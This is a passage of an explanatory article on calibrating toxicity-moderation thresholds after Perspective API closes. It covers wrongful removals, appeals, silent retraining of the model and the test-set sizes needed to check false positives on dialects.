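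Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025. Since people posted hundreds of billions of items, even 0.05 per cent would be at least 100 million mistakes.

Users in the European Union can also take disputes to independent bodies, but these need to see the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) found that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. Someone suspended after several strikes for a reclaimed slur may therefore have no one outside the company who can check whether the strikes were fair. Platforms should keep each removed post, with the rule and score that led to its removal, at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

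### Setting thresholds again after Perspective API

Many websites will have to choose new thresholds when Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw says on the Perspective API site that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool like it. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service and names no successor, saying only that Perspective inspired various tools. Staff at Discourse have been referring forum owners to general language models.

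A threshold set for one moderation system will not carry over to another, because a score of 0.7 from one may correspond to 0.3 or 0.95 from the other. In their audit, Chance and Chang used a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective and 0.5 for ShieldGemma. They note that OpenAI doesn't disclose the threshold at which its moderation service flags a text.

Perspective's scores were easy to misread even before the closure. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain that Jigsaw adjusted them to a set of texts, half of which were toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90 per cent chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean only about a 4 per cent chance among the million posts in the example, where one in 200 is abusive.

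Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. A website that kept the same threshold would in effect have changed its rule without knowing it. Operators of the replacements should stay on one model version where the supplier allows it, and repeat their tests after every update.

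Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so a website can still compare a new system with Perspective after its closure. The website should have speakers of the relevant dialects read the texts on which the two systems disagree. Choosing a threshold only to flag as many posts as before could preserve Perspective's mistakes with dialect and reclaimed slurs.

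Setting a threshold for automatic removal requires a larger test set than most dialects have. If a system flags none of 300 harmless posts in a dialect, its false-positive rate there could still be as high as 1 per cent. A builder would need to test about 3,000 harmless posts in that dialect, with none flagged, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Until a platform has that evidence, it should send flagged posts in the dialect to reviewers who speak it.
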